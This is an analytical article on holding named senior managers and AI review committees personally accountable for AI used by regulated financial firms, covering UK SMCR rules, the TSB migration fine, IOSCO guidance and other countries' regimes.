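# Named managers and AI review committees as human oversight of AI in regulated industries

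## What is proposed, and the problem it answers

Named-manager oversight requires a regulated firm to name a senior manager who answers personally to the regulator for the artificial intelligence (AI) the firm uses. In some versions, an AI review committee, a group of people with mixed expertise, advises that manager. The legal scholars Dirk Zetzsche, Douglas Arner, Ross Buckley and Brian Tang developed the approach for financial firms in a 2020 working paper and a 2021 law review article. They built on manager-responsibility regimes, which many countries introduced after the 2008 financial crisis to make named senior managers of banks and similar firms personally answerable for defined parts of the business. They also suggested that other regulated industries could use the same design.

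Suppose a bank buys a model that gives loan applicants better scores if they use their phones every day. Members of a religion that keeps one day a week free of phones score lower, and the bank turns some of them down. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Buckley, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2021) gives phone-based scoring as an example of how a credit model can discriminate through the data it relies on. In this imagined case, nobody meant to exclude anyone, and nobody can tell rejected applicants what counted against them. The loan officer only passed on the result, the vendor built the model but did not lend the money, the data team checked the model's accuracy, and the board approved a budget. The proposal would make a named manager, already on file with the regulator, answerable for the refusals.

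A bank needs a licence to open, a public supervisor monitors it for as long as it operates, and the supervisor or a court can punish breaches with fines, orders or bans on individuals. Insurance, aviation and medicines are regulated in broadly the same way. AI complicates each stage. A firm that seeks a financial licence for a business built on AI has to describe how the system works, how it protects clients, how much capital the firm holds against the risks and what happens if the system fails. When harm follows, the regulator usually has to prove negligence or ill intent by the firm or its staff, and with the credit model it is hard to say whose negligence that would be.

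### The black box problem

Buckley and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the black box problem, which they define as the risk that an AI system produces harmful results that people fail to foresee or notice. Under their definition, this can happen because people do not understand the system's internal workings or because nobody supervises it. Better explanations address only the first cause, so a perfectly transparent system can still do damage for years if nobody monitors it.

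An order type on the Nasdaq stock exchange shows how opaque an approved system can be. Each order of this type waits, usually for no more than 2.5 milliseconds, before it can trade. A model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a measured goal) uses more than 140 data points to reset the wait every 30 seconds. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved the model in September 2023, but said that its complete details were for most purposes "not readily intelligible" and that even Nasdaq would find it immensely difficult to predict the waiting times precisely. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), through which the world's securities regulators coordinate, described the case in a March 2025 consultation report.

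The Australian bank Westpac illustrates a different problem, lack of supervision. It wrote its own software for handling remittances, which contained several programming faults. Over five years the bank committed 23 million breaches of financial crime law, including failures to report suspicious transfers. In 2020 the Federal Court of Australia confirmed a penalty of A$1.3 billion, then the largest civil penalty in the country's history. Buckley and colleagues rightly use the case to show how large a technology failure can grow. It is weaker evidence about AI, because they attribute the penalty mostly to poor risk management, and a competent programmer could have understood everything they describe.

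### Two meanings of "human in the loop"

Both papers carry the subtitle "Putting the Human in the Loop", a phrase with two meanings that are easy to confuse.

In everyday use, a "human in the loop" is a person who checks single decisions, such as an investment adviser who reads a machine's suggested portfolio before recommending it to a client. Similarly, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects for them. Some lawyers read it as a right to insist that a human step in. Under Singapore's AI governance framework, firms are meant to decide when a human should be in the loop, over the loop or out of it, given the risk they are willing to accept.

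"Human in the loop" can also mean a person who answers for the system as a whole, and the proposal depends on this meaning. Buckley and colleagues want humans in the loop so that some person or group is responsible for what the AI does. The responsible manager may never see an individual loan application.

A firm can have either kind of human without the other. A junior clerk might approve every refusal by hand but have no power to change the model, while a senior manager might answer for a lending system that runs with no manual checks. The clerk can stop a wrong refusal but will probably miss a pattern spread over thousands of files. The manager can find that pattern by asking for the right figures, though usually too late to help the people already turned away.

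Regulators have begun to separate checking decisions from overall accountability. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, questioned the human in the loop as a control and suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more. This contrast makes sense only if "human in the loop" means a person who checks decisions. The 2020 and 2021 papers count overall accountability as a way of keeping a human in the loop.

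### The argument for personal responsibility

Zetzsche, Arner and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, start from three difficulties that AI creates for supervisors.

- Information asymmetry: vendors often understand their algorithms far better than the banks that buy them or the supervisors who inspect the banks, and commercial secrecy gives vendors a reason not to explain.
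- Data dependency: a system's effects depend on the data it receives, so a credit model that treated two groups evenly on one pool of data may treat them unevenly on another.
- Interdependency: AI systems react to one another. Trading algorithms built on similar models may all sell at the same moment, and self-learning pricing systems may settle on high prices without any agreement between the firms that own them.

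The 2021 article concludes from these difficulties that supervision from outside the firm will be weak, and it checks this conclusion against the tools supervisors have. Licensing each AI system, the obvious tool, would require a supervisor to test the system on some set of data, and the results would mean little if the live data differed. Developers change their programs often, sometimes almost daily, and reapproval is slow and expensive. A system that keeps learning after approval also comes to differ from the version the supervisor approved.

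The article also considers giving an algorithm limited legal personality, with its own capital and an automatic shut-off when the money runs out, but rejects the idea because nobody could set the right amount of capital for a system whose limits are vague. Penalties would not work either, since fines and public censure have no effect on software, and a regulator who cannot establish how a system works will struggle to prove that anyone was at fault.

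It is less clear how strong a conclusion this supports. The 2020 paper calls regulation by traditional means "challenging" even for authorities with unlimited resources and expertise. *Regulating AI in Finance*, a short summary by Zetzsche, Arner and colleagues for the Oxford law faculty's blog, goes further, calling it "nigh impossible".

The SEC's approval of Nasdaq's model is evidence against the stronger wording. The SEC relied on fixed limits to the waiting time, a list of the data used, a white paper on the algorithm, tests for explainability and unfair bias, and a statement of which later changes, beyond routine retraining, would need fresh approval. It did not need to follow the model's every step. The condition on later changes fairly directly addresses the worry that a learning system will change until its original approval no longer fits. But the Nasdaq model makes one narrow choice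 within a range set in advance, and such limits would be much harder to set for a model that grants loans or looks for money laundering. The premise seems right for much of the AI a bank runs, but too strong for AI in general.

The next step in the argument is that regulators should require firms to govern themselves well. A firm is better placed than its supervisor because it can examine its own data, refuse to buy from a vendor who will not explain the product, and switch the system off. Buckley and colleagues raise an objection themselves: if a specialist supervisor cannot control these systems, why should a senior manager who takes no part in data gathering or coding do any better?

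They reply that a manager who faces personal sanctions has strong reasons to learn how the system works and to improve the firm's controls. They also report having observed senior finance professionals, some of them at major Australian banks, accept assurances from AI developers that they would not accept from other suppliers. This evidence is anecdotal, but if part of the information gap exists because buyers do not insist on answers, a buyer with more to lose may well close that part.

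Incentives do less when managers cannot get the information they need. A manager at one bank cannot inspect its competitors' algorithms, so even very good internal governance does not remove interdependency. Buckley and colleagues treat tacit collusion between AI systems mainly as a problem of managers being unwilling to give up a profit, which personal liability would counter. Their account leaves out managers who do not know the collusion is happening.

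The last step in the argument is that a named manager prevents anyone from escaping liability by blaming the machine. The manager is responsible for their own conduct and for their staff, outside contractors and technology, including AI when it goes wrong.

Read literally, this would be liability without fault, but the proposal does not go quite that far. In the blog summary, due diligence and explainability are also described as "the keys to their personal defence" for managers. The British and Australian regimes on which the proposal builds expect managers to take reasonable steps, a standard that allows for failures no sensible person could have prevented. The practical effect is therefore narrower than the slogan suggests, though still considerable. Pleading that nobody understood the system more or less admits to deploying it without finding out. But a manager who investigated properly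 and was still surprised may have a defence, and the question of who answers for the harm then goes back to the firm.

### The parts of the design

The design has four parts. First, a named manager takes responsibility for the AI used in a given area of the business, under an existing manager-responsibility regime. Second, the firm must carry out AI due diligence, investigating a system's data, functions, limits and risks before buying or deploying it. Third, the system must be explainable, so that at least the responsible manager and the regulator can get a usable account of its functions, limits and risks for as long as it is in use. Fourth, an independent AI review committee adds outside expertise in some cases, while management and the board remain responsible.

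Zetzsche and colleagues present their design as an addition to the three lines of defence, the standard division of a firm's internal control into the business units that take risks, the functions that oversee risk and compliance, and internal audit. They do not propose a new regulator or a separate AI statute. Much of the appeal is that a country that already has a manager-responsibility regime could adopt most of the design by amending that regime.

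The authors think the approach could work beyond finance. In 2020 they said it was likely to be the most effective one "potentially in any regulated industry". The 2021 article ends by describing its great potential for "any other regulated industry facing black box issues arising from AI". Both statements are hedged, and the analysis behind them is almost entirely about finance, which already had the regimes, the supervisors and the habit of holding individuals to account. The authors do not examine whether a hospital or an airline has anything equivalent to build on.

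### Support from securities regulators

In June 2020, IOSCO consulted on guidance for securities firms and asset managers that use AI. Its first proposed measure was that regulators should consider requiring firms to designate senior management responsible for overseeing the development, testing, deployment, monitoring and control of AI. Buckley and colleagues welcomed this as "precisely along the lines" of their own proposal.

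The final text, IOSCO's *The use of artificial intelligence and machine learning by market intermediaries* (2021), keeps the measure, but "precisely" overstates the match. The guidance is not binding and only recommends that regulators consider the requirement. It adds that a suitably senior and knowledgeable person should sign off a system's first deployment and any substantial update, but it allows "groups of individuals" to fill that role, which weakens the idea of a single accountable person. The measure also carries no personal penalty, so a country would have to provide one in its own law.

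The 22 responses IOSCO received to the consultation were divided over how much senior managers need to know. Some respondents saw no need for the person who signs off to have special knowledge of AI, while others supported the measure. The final guidance lets senior managers who lack technical knowledge appoint staff to support them while they keep "ultimate accountability". It does not resolve whether someone can meaningfully answer for a system that only their staff understand.

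IOSCO seems to have wanted the measure because of what it learned from firms. Most firms agreed that their senior leadership was ultimately responsible for AI, but many had no compliance staff with the programming background to challenge a machine-learning model. Some kept such poor records that compliance staff had only a limited view of which parts of the business relied on AI.

In its 2025 consultation report, IOSCO found that the risk areas it had identified in 2021, including governance and oversight, were still relevant. On 25 May 2026 it published a toolkit for supervisors. Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit* (2026) describes the toolkit as building on that earlier work and extending to generative AI and to agentic systems, which carry out tasks with some independence. Governance and risk management is one of the toolkit's four main areas, and supervisors can take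 a separate extract into on-site inspections. XBRL International's *IOSCO publishes supervisory toolkit for AI regulation* (2026) lists the increasing opacity of black-box models among the concerns in the toolkit. IOSCO also opened a survey, due to close on 26 June 2026, of how firms govern, disclose and keep records of their AI systems.

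## How manager-responsibility regimes work

IOSCO left personal penalties to national law, which in the UK means the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR). The regime took effect for banks in March 2016 and expanded in stages to most of the financial sector by 2019. Several later regimes in other countries include parts of it.

Two regulators run the regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks, insurers and major investment firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat their customers and behave in markets. Both supervise banks, but only the FCA supervises small financial advisers.

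### From appointment to sanction

*PS12/26* (2026), a PRA policy statement on changes to the regime, explains that the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 applies to people who manage some aspect of a firm's affairs that could have serious consequences for the firm or for other interests in the UK. The regulators turn this broad definition into a list of numbered senior management functions. SMF1 is the chief executive. SMF7 covers people elsewhere in a corporate group who have significant influence over the UK firm. SMF18, "other overall responsibility", covers the most senior executive in charge of an area who holds no other function on the list. The regulators also prescribe responsibilities that a firm must give to one of its senior managers, such as ensuring that the firm meets its duties under the SMCR.

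Before anyone takes up one of these functions, the firm must satisfy itself that the person is fit and proper, which means honest, competent and financially sound. It then applies to the regulator for approval, which the regulator can refuse. The law allows three months for a decision. The PRA's median decision time fell from 62 days in the winter of 2024–25 to 28 days a year later.

The application includes a statement of responsibilities, which records what the manager answers for. Banks, insurers and larger firms of other kinds also keep a management responsibilities map, which shows how duties and reporting lines fit together across the firm. The map helps a regulator find gaps that can be easy to miss when reading the statements separately, such as no manager being responsible for payments. Firms must keep both documents up to date "at all times".

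Staff below this level who could do significant harm to the firm or its customers fall under the certification part of the regime. The firm itself vets them and must certify every year that each is fit and proper. Conduct rules apply to nearly all employees, but not to ancillary staff such as caterers. Those covered must act with integrity and with due skill, care and diligence. Senior managers must also take reasonable steps to control their part of the business, ensure that it complies with regulation, and delegate only to suitable people and oversee their work. They must also tell the regulator anything it would reasonably expect to know.

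A regulator that finds misconduct can fine the manager, censure them publicly, suspend or restrict their approval, or ban them from the industry. The manager can take the case to an independent tribunal. None of these penalties compensates customers, so in the imagined case of the phone-based credit model, a fine on the responsible manager would not directly help the people the bank turned away.

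### What the regulator must prove

The central provision is the duty of responsibility. To use it against a manager, the regulator must establish on the balance of probabilities that:

1. the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
2. at the time, the manager was responsible for managing the activities in which the breach occurred; and
3. the manager did not take the steps that one could reasonably expect of a person in that post to stop the breach from happening or continuing.

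The statement of responsibilities and the map usually show who was in charge, so most of the argument is about whether the manager took reasonable steps. The regulator can also act against a manager who personally broke a conduct rule or was knowingly concerned in the firm's breach.

The Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013 originally placed the burden of proof on the manager. Once a bank had broken a rule, the responsible manager would have been guilty of misconduct unless they satisfied the regulator that they had taken reasonable steps. Banks and their lawyers objected that this presumed guilt. In October 2015, five months before the regime was due to start, the Treasury announced that it would drop the presumption. By then the government was planning to extend the SMCR to tens of thousands of smaller firms and considered a reversed burden disproportionate for them. The presumption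 was not in force when the regime started, and the Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016 replaced it with the present duty that May.

This matters most when the evidence is thin. A manager whose firm's files contain no evidence either way about what they did would have lost under the 2013 wording and might well escape under the present one. The practical difference is probably smaller, because the regulator can demand documents and interviews, and the absence of any record of checks is itself part of the case against the manager. Still, a regulator investigating an opaque system now has to work out for itself what a competent manager would have done about it.

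The manager's liability is separate from the firm's. A firm can break a rule through many small errors for which no senior person was to blame, and the regulator can then fine only the firm. Harm or a breach alone does not make the manager liable, because the duty is not one of strict liability.

Criminal liability is much narrower. The 2013 Act made it an offence for a senior manager to take a decision that causes a bank to fail, with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison. A prosecutor must show that the manager knew of the risk to the bank and that their conduct fell far below what one could reasonably expect. An ordinary SMCR case does not require proof that the manager knew of the risk, and it cannot lead to prison.

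### The fine on TSB's chief information officer

The UK case that most resembles an AI failure is an ordinary computer migration at TSB, a retail bank with about 5.2 million customers. TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computers. The Spanish bank Sabadell made a takeover bid for TSB in March 2015 and planned to move it to a new British version of its own platform. Sabadell's technology subsidiaries, known together as SABIS, were to design, build, test and operate the system.

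Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was in charge of the move. He had joined from Sabadell in October 2015. While at Sabadell, he had also been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company, so he was now overseeing a supplier he used to run.

The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) shows how the regime's documents make a person responsible for an activity. Abarca held SMF18. His statement of responsibilities made him responsible for designing and managing the migration programme, and TSB's responsibilities map made him accountable for building and implementing it. The bank's risk register listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would cause instability and poor results for customers. He and another senior manager shared responsibility for TSB's compliance with the PRA's outsourcing rules, and his share included the relationship with SABIS.

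TSB planned to switch over in November 2017, but the programme ran late and the bank postponed. Abarca was instrumental in that decision. By then TSB had put a few services live on the new platform, including its mobile app and cash machines, and all had had problems. In October 2017, Abarca and other executives reported defects that testing had missed and slow recovery from incidents. In a report to the board that month, the chief risk officer raised the concern that TSB still could not understand its exposure to the services SABIS would provide. SABIS depended on 85 subcontractors, 11 of which provided critical or important functions, and TSB had no direct contracts with them for this work.

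On 4 April 2018 SABIS asked four subcontractors it considered critical to confirm that they were ready. Three replied by the next day, and SABIS wrote to Abarca that it was confident in the platform, that a few tests remained, and that it expected no problem getting the last confirmation. The fourth reply arrived on 10 April, the day TSB's board met to decide whether to give up its option to stay on a copy of the Lloyds system. Nearly all these assurances carried caveats about unfinished tasks or tests.

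SABIS completed the remaining tests on 17 April. Abarca did not ask for an updated letter. That day he told the board, in a single paragraph, that SABIS was prepared and that he was "satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon". The memorandum recommending the switch was 972 pages long, but the board's papers did not include the SABIS letter.

TSB switched over on the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The customer data moved successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did branch systems. The disruption affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not resolve it until 10 December.

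The PRA found that Abarca had broken Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2, which requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulation. He had not ensured that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after the early services went wrong. He had not obtained enough assurance that the preparatory work was complete or that SABIS had proper control over its subcontractors. He had also relied too heavily on a letter that was, to some extent, a statement of good intentions, without checking whether SABIS had questioned what its subcontractors told it. Contracts that met the outsourcing rules did not excuse him, because TSB also had to oversee the supplier in practice.

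The PRA calculated the fine as 15% of his £777,356.86 income for the preceding tax year, or £116,600. A 30% discount for settling early reduced it to £81,620. The PRA made no finding of dishonesty, recklessness or personal gain, and it did not increase the fine for deterrence. It fined TSB itself £18.9 million in December 2022, after the same discount, which was more than 230 times as much.

The PRA acted against Abarca under the conduct rule, not the duty of responsibility. The rule applies nearly the same test of reasonable steps but does not require the regulator to prove first that the firm committed a breach, though in this case the PRA had already found one. Because Abarca settled, no tribunal has examined whether the PRA set the right standard. The notice also does not show that harder questions would have prevented the failure. The immediate causes were faults in configuration, capacity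 and coding, and the PRA says only that Abarca's failings contributed to the disruption.

Even so, the case shows fairly clearly what a regulator will ask of a manager who buys in a complex system. The PRA expected Abarca to notice that the supplier's letter set out only what it hoped would happen, to connect the letter with months of evidence that the supplier was struggling, and to ask again once the tests were finished. It did not expect him to find the coding faults himself, and a manager could meet its expectations without understanding the software. The conduct the PRA penalised resembles the trust in AI developers that Buckley and colleagues observed among senior bankers.

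The TSB case also shows that a firm's formal controls may help little if a manager passes on weak evidence. TSB had a risk function, internal auditors and outside consultants who wrote more than 40 reports, but the board relied on Abarca to tell it whether SABIS was ready.

### How other countries vary the design

Regimes in other jurisdictions also use named managers with documented responsibilities, but they differ in how far they bind firms, whom they cover and what consequences a manager can face.

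| Regime | Legal force | Firms covered | Consequences for the individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: SMCR (2016) | Statute and binding rules | Most financial firms | Fine, public censure, restriction or ban |
| Australia: Banking Executive Accountability Regime, BEAR (2018) | Statute | Banks and other deposit-takers | Disqualification and loss of deferred pay |
| Australia: Financial Accountability Regime, FAR (2024) | Statute | Banks, then insurers and pension fund trustees from 2025 | Disqualification and loss of deferred pay; no direct fine for failing in the duties |
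| Hong Kong: managers-in-charge (2017) | Regulator's circular, resting on existing law | Licensed securities and futures firms | Existing powers: reprimand, fine, suspension or ban |
| Singapore: Guidelines on Individual Accountability and Conduct (2021) | Guidelines, not binding | Most financial institutions, with lighter expectations for small ones | None under the guidelines themselves |
| Ireland: Senior Executive Accountability Regime (2024) | Statute and regulations | Banks, insurers and some investment firms | Fine of up to €1 million, reprimand or disqualification |
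| South Korea: responsibility maps (2024) | Statute | Financial firms in stages, starting with banks and financial holding companies | Disciplinary measures up to suspension or a dismissal recommendation; leniency for due care |
| EU: key function holders | Directives that member states write into national law | Insurers and banks | Mainly removal or refusal as unsuitable; other penalties depend on national law |

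Ireland's regime is the closest to the British one. It includes statements of responsibilities and a map of responsibilities across the whole firm. Senior executives have a legal duty to take reasonable steps, and the regulator has to show that they did not.

Australia relies more on pay. Under FAR, firms must hold back at least 40% of their most senior people's variable pay for at least four years, with an exception for small amounts, and must reduce that pay when someone fails to meet their accountability duties. An early version of the reform would have let courts fine individuals for such failures, but the government removed that provision before Parliament passed the law. FAR still added to the duty executives had under BEAR to take reasonable steps to protect the bank's financial standing, by also requiring reasonable steps to prevent serious breaches of a list of financial laws. The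 added duty would apply much more readily to a model that treats customers badly but does not threaten the bank.

Hong Kong's securities regulator asked firms to name a manager in charge of each of eight core functions, including information technology, and to submit an organisation chart. This created no new offence or duty. The regulator could already discipline anyone involved in managing a licensed firm, with fines of up to HK$10 million or three times the profit made or loss avoided, whichever is higher. Naming managers made it easier to identify whom to discipline.

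In Singapore, failing to follow the guidelines is not an offence, but it can affect the risk rating that the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, gives a firm. The authority also has separate powers over unfit individuals. A Singaporean bank might produce much the same documents as a British one, but its manager would face a much less direct threat of punishment.

South Korea's regime starts with a responsibility map, a document in which a financial firm must name the executive responsible for internal control in each area. The chief executive has a general duty to oversee internal control across the firm. Executives who can show that they took due care may receive a lighter sanction or none, which gives them a strong reason to keep records.

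The EU's key function holders are the people in charge of functions such as risk management, compliance, internal audit and actuarial work. The PRA notes that the concept comes from Solvency II, the EU's regime for insurers. The rules mostly test whether these people are suitable for the job and do not make them answer for whatever goes wrong in an area of business. The latest EU banking directive, which member states had to apply from January 2026, moves closer to the British model by requiring banks to write individual statements of duties and a map of who does what.

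The argument for naming a manager for AI depends largely on that manager fearing a personal sanction, and the table suggests that many countries could name managers without creating much of that fear. In Ireland, adding AI to an executive's existing statement of responsibilities would expose the executive to a possible fine. In Singapore, the same step would mainly clarify who is in charge. That may still help supervisors get answers sooner, because they would know whom to call, but it is a weaker mechanism than the one Zetzsche and colleagues describe.

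### What the UK loosened in 2026

In 2025 the British government and both regulators set out to halve the regulatory burden of the SMCR while keeping individual accountability. They published the first results on 22 April 2026. The regulators changed what they could under their existing powers, and the Treasury announced what it would ask Parliament to repeal.

Most of the regulators' own changes took effect on 24 April, as the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) sets out. One of them lets temporary cover last longer. Previously, a firm with an unexpected vacancy could use an unapproved stand-in for up to twelve weeks, and had to apply for approval and receive it within that time. Now the firm only has to apply within twelve weeks, and the stand-in can continue until the regulator decides. The regulator has three months to decide, so an unapproved person could run a critical function for almost six months.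 In return, the regulators extended the senior managers' conduct rules to stand-ins. Many firms asked for 24 to 26 weeks to apply, but the PRA refused because it expects firms to plan for succession.

Firms can also wait up to six months before sending the regulator an updated statement of responsibilities or map, and if several things have changed, they need only send the latest version. They must still keep the documents current internally, so a regulator investigating a failure can find out who was responsible on the day it happened. But a supervisor who checks the regulator's file before a failure may see an arrangement that ended months ago.

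The full text of the FCA's statement, *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026), also includes new guidance on SMF18, the function Abarca held. The guidance is meant to reduce the number of people firms put forward for the function. The FCA expects the holder to be the most senior person reporting to the governing body on the area concerned. It dropped a proposed condition that the holder have equal status with the executive directors, after firms with complex structures called it too restrictive. Depending on how firms read the guidance, some heads of technology who sit one level down may leave the regime, and their superiors would then answer for the systems.

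The remaining changes are mostly administrative. Criminal record checks stay valid for six months instead of three, and firms can issue certificates by email. The FCA no longer requires overlapping certifications for the same person, a change it expected to cut the number of certification roles by about 15%. The size thresholds above which firms face the fuller "enhanced" version of the regime also rose in line with inflation from 10 July.

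The PRA did, however, widen SMF7 to include owners of a firm, and their representatives, who have significant influence over its day-to-day management. It left its guidance on reasonable steps unchanged.

HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) goes further, but most of its proposals depend on new legislation. The Treasury plans to remove from statute the certification regime, the detailed provisions on statements of responsibilities, and the requirements that firms report conduct breaches and train staff in the rules. The regulators could then write their own, lighter requirements. For some senior functions, firms would assess candidates themselves and notify the regulator of the appointment instead of seeking prior approval. People appointed this way would have the same duties as other senior managers. The plan would not change the duty of responsibility.

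Most of the 58 responses to the Treasury's consultation supported these ideas. Firms with many certified staff described doing thousands of assessments a year, and several respondents called the certificate a formality that added little to what firms already record. A minority worried that unsuitable people would get through under pressure from a parent company, or that responsibilities would become unclear without statutory rules for documenting them. Several firms also said the accountability regime itself puts off foreign candidates, particularly Americans, which the reforms would not change.

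The regulators opened consultations on the second phase on 22 October 2026. The FCA estimates that the changes would save firms £229.9 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). The Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026) says that far fewer roles would face enhanced checks by the regulators. *FCA proposes scrapping Certification Regime in SM&CR overhaul* (Recamara, 2026) reports that the Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body for insurance underwriters, wants the changes sooner. But some lawyers warn in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* that replacing approval with notification could let the wrong people into senior posts.

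For AI oversight, the loss of certification may matter more than the changes to approval. One existing certification function covers staff who approve and monitor trading algorithms, so the regime already applies to some people who work directly with automated systems. If the regulators do not replace it with something similar, those staff would still be subject to the conduct rules, but the firm would no longer have to certify each year that they are fit for the work. Oversight would then depend more on the senior manager above them.

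The requirements for statements of responsibilities may also change. Regulators rely heavily on these statements to show that a manager was in charge, and in Abarca's case the PRA quoted his at length. The regulators have kept the requirement so far, but once Parliament repeals the statutory provisions, they will decide in their own rules how detailed the statements must be. Parliament will probably make the repeal through the *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) on UK Parliament's website, a Treasury bill that had passed the House of Lords and was before the Commons in late November 2026.

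## Which manager answers for an AI system

The SMCR shows who answers for each part of a firm's business, but its list of functions and prescribed responsibilities has no entry for AI. In the imagined bank with the phone-based credit model, the refusals might be the responsibility of an executive in charge of all the bank's AI, the head of operations, technology or risk, or the head of consumer lending. The directors might also answer as a board. The choice is difficult because the people who understand a model often don't decide what the bank uses it for.

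### A dedicated AI manager

One person in charge of all a firm's AI could build up expertise, notice that two departments have bought the same faulty model, and give the regulator a single point of contact. In October 2022 the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA asked in discussion paper DP5/22 whether to create a prescribed responsibility for AI. A senior manager would have overseen the development, testing, deployment, monitoring and control of AI, according to DLA Piper's blog *Financial Services in Focus*. IOSCO had listed the same five activities in its guidance the year before. A prescribed responsibility would have been a smaller change than a new senior management function, because a firm could have given it to an existing senior manager.

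The Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023) summarises the 54 responses the regulators received. Most respondents opposed making one manager responsible for a firm's AI. Several argued that a firm has too many uses of AI for one person to answer for, or that existing prescribed responsibilities and statements of responsibilities covered them or could do so. Many wanted managers in each business area to stay accountable for the AI used there. Some objected to singling out one technology, and two feared overloading the chief operations officer, who was most likely to get the job. The minority in favour thought the change would give firms an incentive to take accountability for AI seriously.

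Banks and industry bodies sent over 40% of the responses, and their executives would have carried the new duty. The result is therefore better evidence of what firms wanted than of what would work. The argument about the number of uses is also probably weaker than it looks. Under the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), a bank already makes the most appropriate senior manager responsible for its overall framework for managing model risk. That manager can leave individual models to others, and a firm could divide responsibility for AI in the same way.

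A better objection to making a manager responsible for "AI" is that the role needs some definition of what counts as AI. Without one, a department could describe its scoring model as ordinary statistics and keep it away from the AI manager. But in response to a different question, most respondents did not want a regulatory definition, because it could soon be out of date, cover too much or too little, and encourage firms to arrange their systems around it.

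Most respondents also thought that firms' existing governance was sufficient or that firms were already adapting it. Yet several asked the regulators to clarify who within a firm is accountable for the results of AI.

The PRA told the government in 2024 that it was not contemplating a specific responsibility for AI. The FCA took a similar position before the House of Commons Treasury Committee on 15 October 2025. David Geale, its executive director of payments and digital finance, told MPs that firms were adopting self-learning models cautiously because "somebody is on the hook" (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, suggested that this meant primarily the chief executive and the chief risk officer. Geale agreed but said that "it depends where it is" and that it could also be the head of the business unit.

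Another MP, John Grady, asked whether the FCA might create a senior management function dedicated to AI. Geale was not sure that the FCA needed one, since the existing framework would cover the responsibility, and he said that failing to understand a system was no defence. He cited enforcement against a high-cost lender that had not adequately understood its own algorithm, but did not say whether the FCA had penalised any individual in that case. He knew of no case in which the FCA had told a firm that its management structure for AI was inadequate.

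In *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026, the Treasury Committee concluded that the regulators were not doing enough about the risks of AI. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the committee wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and on accountability, including how much assurance the FCA expects from senior managers when AI causes harm.

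The Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA replied in April. All three rejected the committee's charge that they were taking a "wait and see" approach (Wiles, 2026, *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*) and said that existing rules already applied to AI. The Bank pointed to its model risk principles, which it planned to build on during 2026, and the FCA cited a 2024 statement on how the SMCR and the FCA's consumer rules apply to AI (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*).

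These replies defend the regime's coverage, which the committee had not really disputed on this point. A manager who accepts that the SMCR applies to AI still needs to know which systems they are responsible for. The FCA published examples of good and poor practice in October 2026. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the regulator reminded firms using agentic AI the following month that their obligations stay with the business and "its senior managers". That phrase doesn't single out one manager, so the choice is left to the firm.

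### The heads of operations, risk and business lines

At larger UK firms, regulators expect the holders of two existing posts to be mainly responsible for technology, including AI. SMF24, the chief operations function, normally covers a firm's systems, and SMF4, the chief risk function, covers its risk controls. Smaller firms that only the FCA supervises often have neither post. The FCA says senior managers at these firms must still take reasonable steps to control any AI in the business they run.

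The head of operations or technology usually controls the engineers and supplier contracts and can switch a system off. That makes them well suited to answer for failures like TSB's, where the computers stopped working. They are less suited to answer for the credit model, because it can run without faults and still reject the wrong people, and a head of technology has no particular reason to check who is rejected.

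A chief risk officer sees across departments and is more independent of the people who profit from a system. But part of the job is to challenge the people who run the firm's systems, so a risk officer who also answered for how well the AI worked would be judging their own performance.

The head of consumer lending knows what the model is for, sees the complaints and can stop using it. This manager also gains from the extra lending, so responsibility would fall on the person most tempted to ignore a problem. Buckley and colleagues expect personal liability to do the most good when it falls on someone in that position. The main objection to holding a business head responsible is that they may depend entirely on technical staff who report to someone else. If five departments use the same model, each manager may answer only for their own department's use while nobody examines the model as a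 whole.

Addleshaw Goddard's lawyers think the present rules can reach all of these people at once, and that a business head is unlikely to escape responsibility by pointing to the colleagues in charge of technology and risk. This closes some gaps, but it can make it harder to bring a case against any one manager, because each can say the failure happened in somebody else's part of the process. The lawyers give the example of a manager who approved a tool but had no responsibility for how it performed afterwards.

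The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for it. Making the whole board answer collectively would avoid having to choose one manager. The board is also the only body with authority over every department, so it should decide how much risk from AI the firm will accept. But collective responsibility again makes it hard to hold any individual responsible, which is the problem manager-responsibility regimes were meant to solve. Directors also rely on what executives tell them, as TSB's board relied on Carlos Abarca.

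The most defensible arrangement probably combines local and central accountability. The business head would answer for what the system does to customers, the head of operations would answer for whether it works as intended, and a third manager would keep the firm-wide list of systems and the rules for approving them. Some respondents to DP5/22 favoured a central AI function or committee and others favoured local accountability, and the regulators noted that a firm could have both. The combination works only if the firm defines where each manager's part ends in the statements of responsibilities, because otherwise it recreates the problem of many hands.

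### Singapore, Hong Kong and Australia

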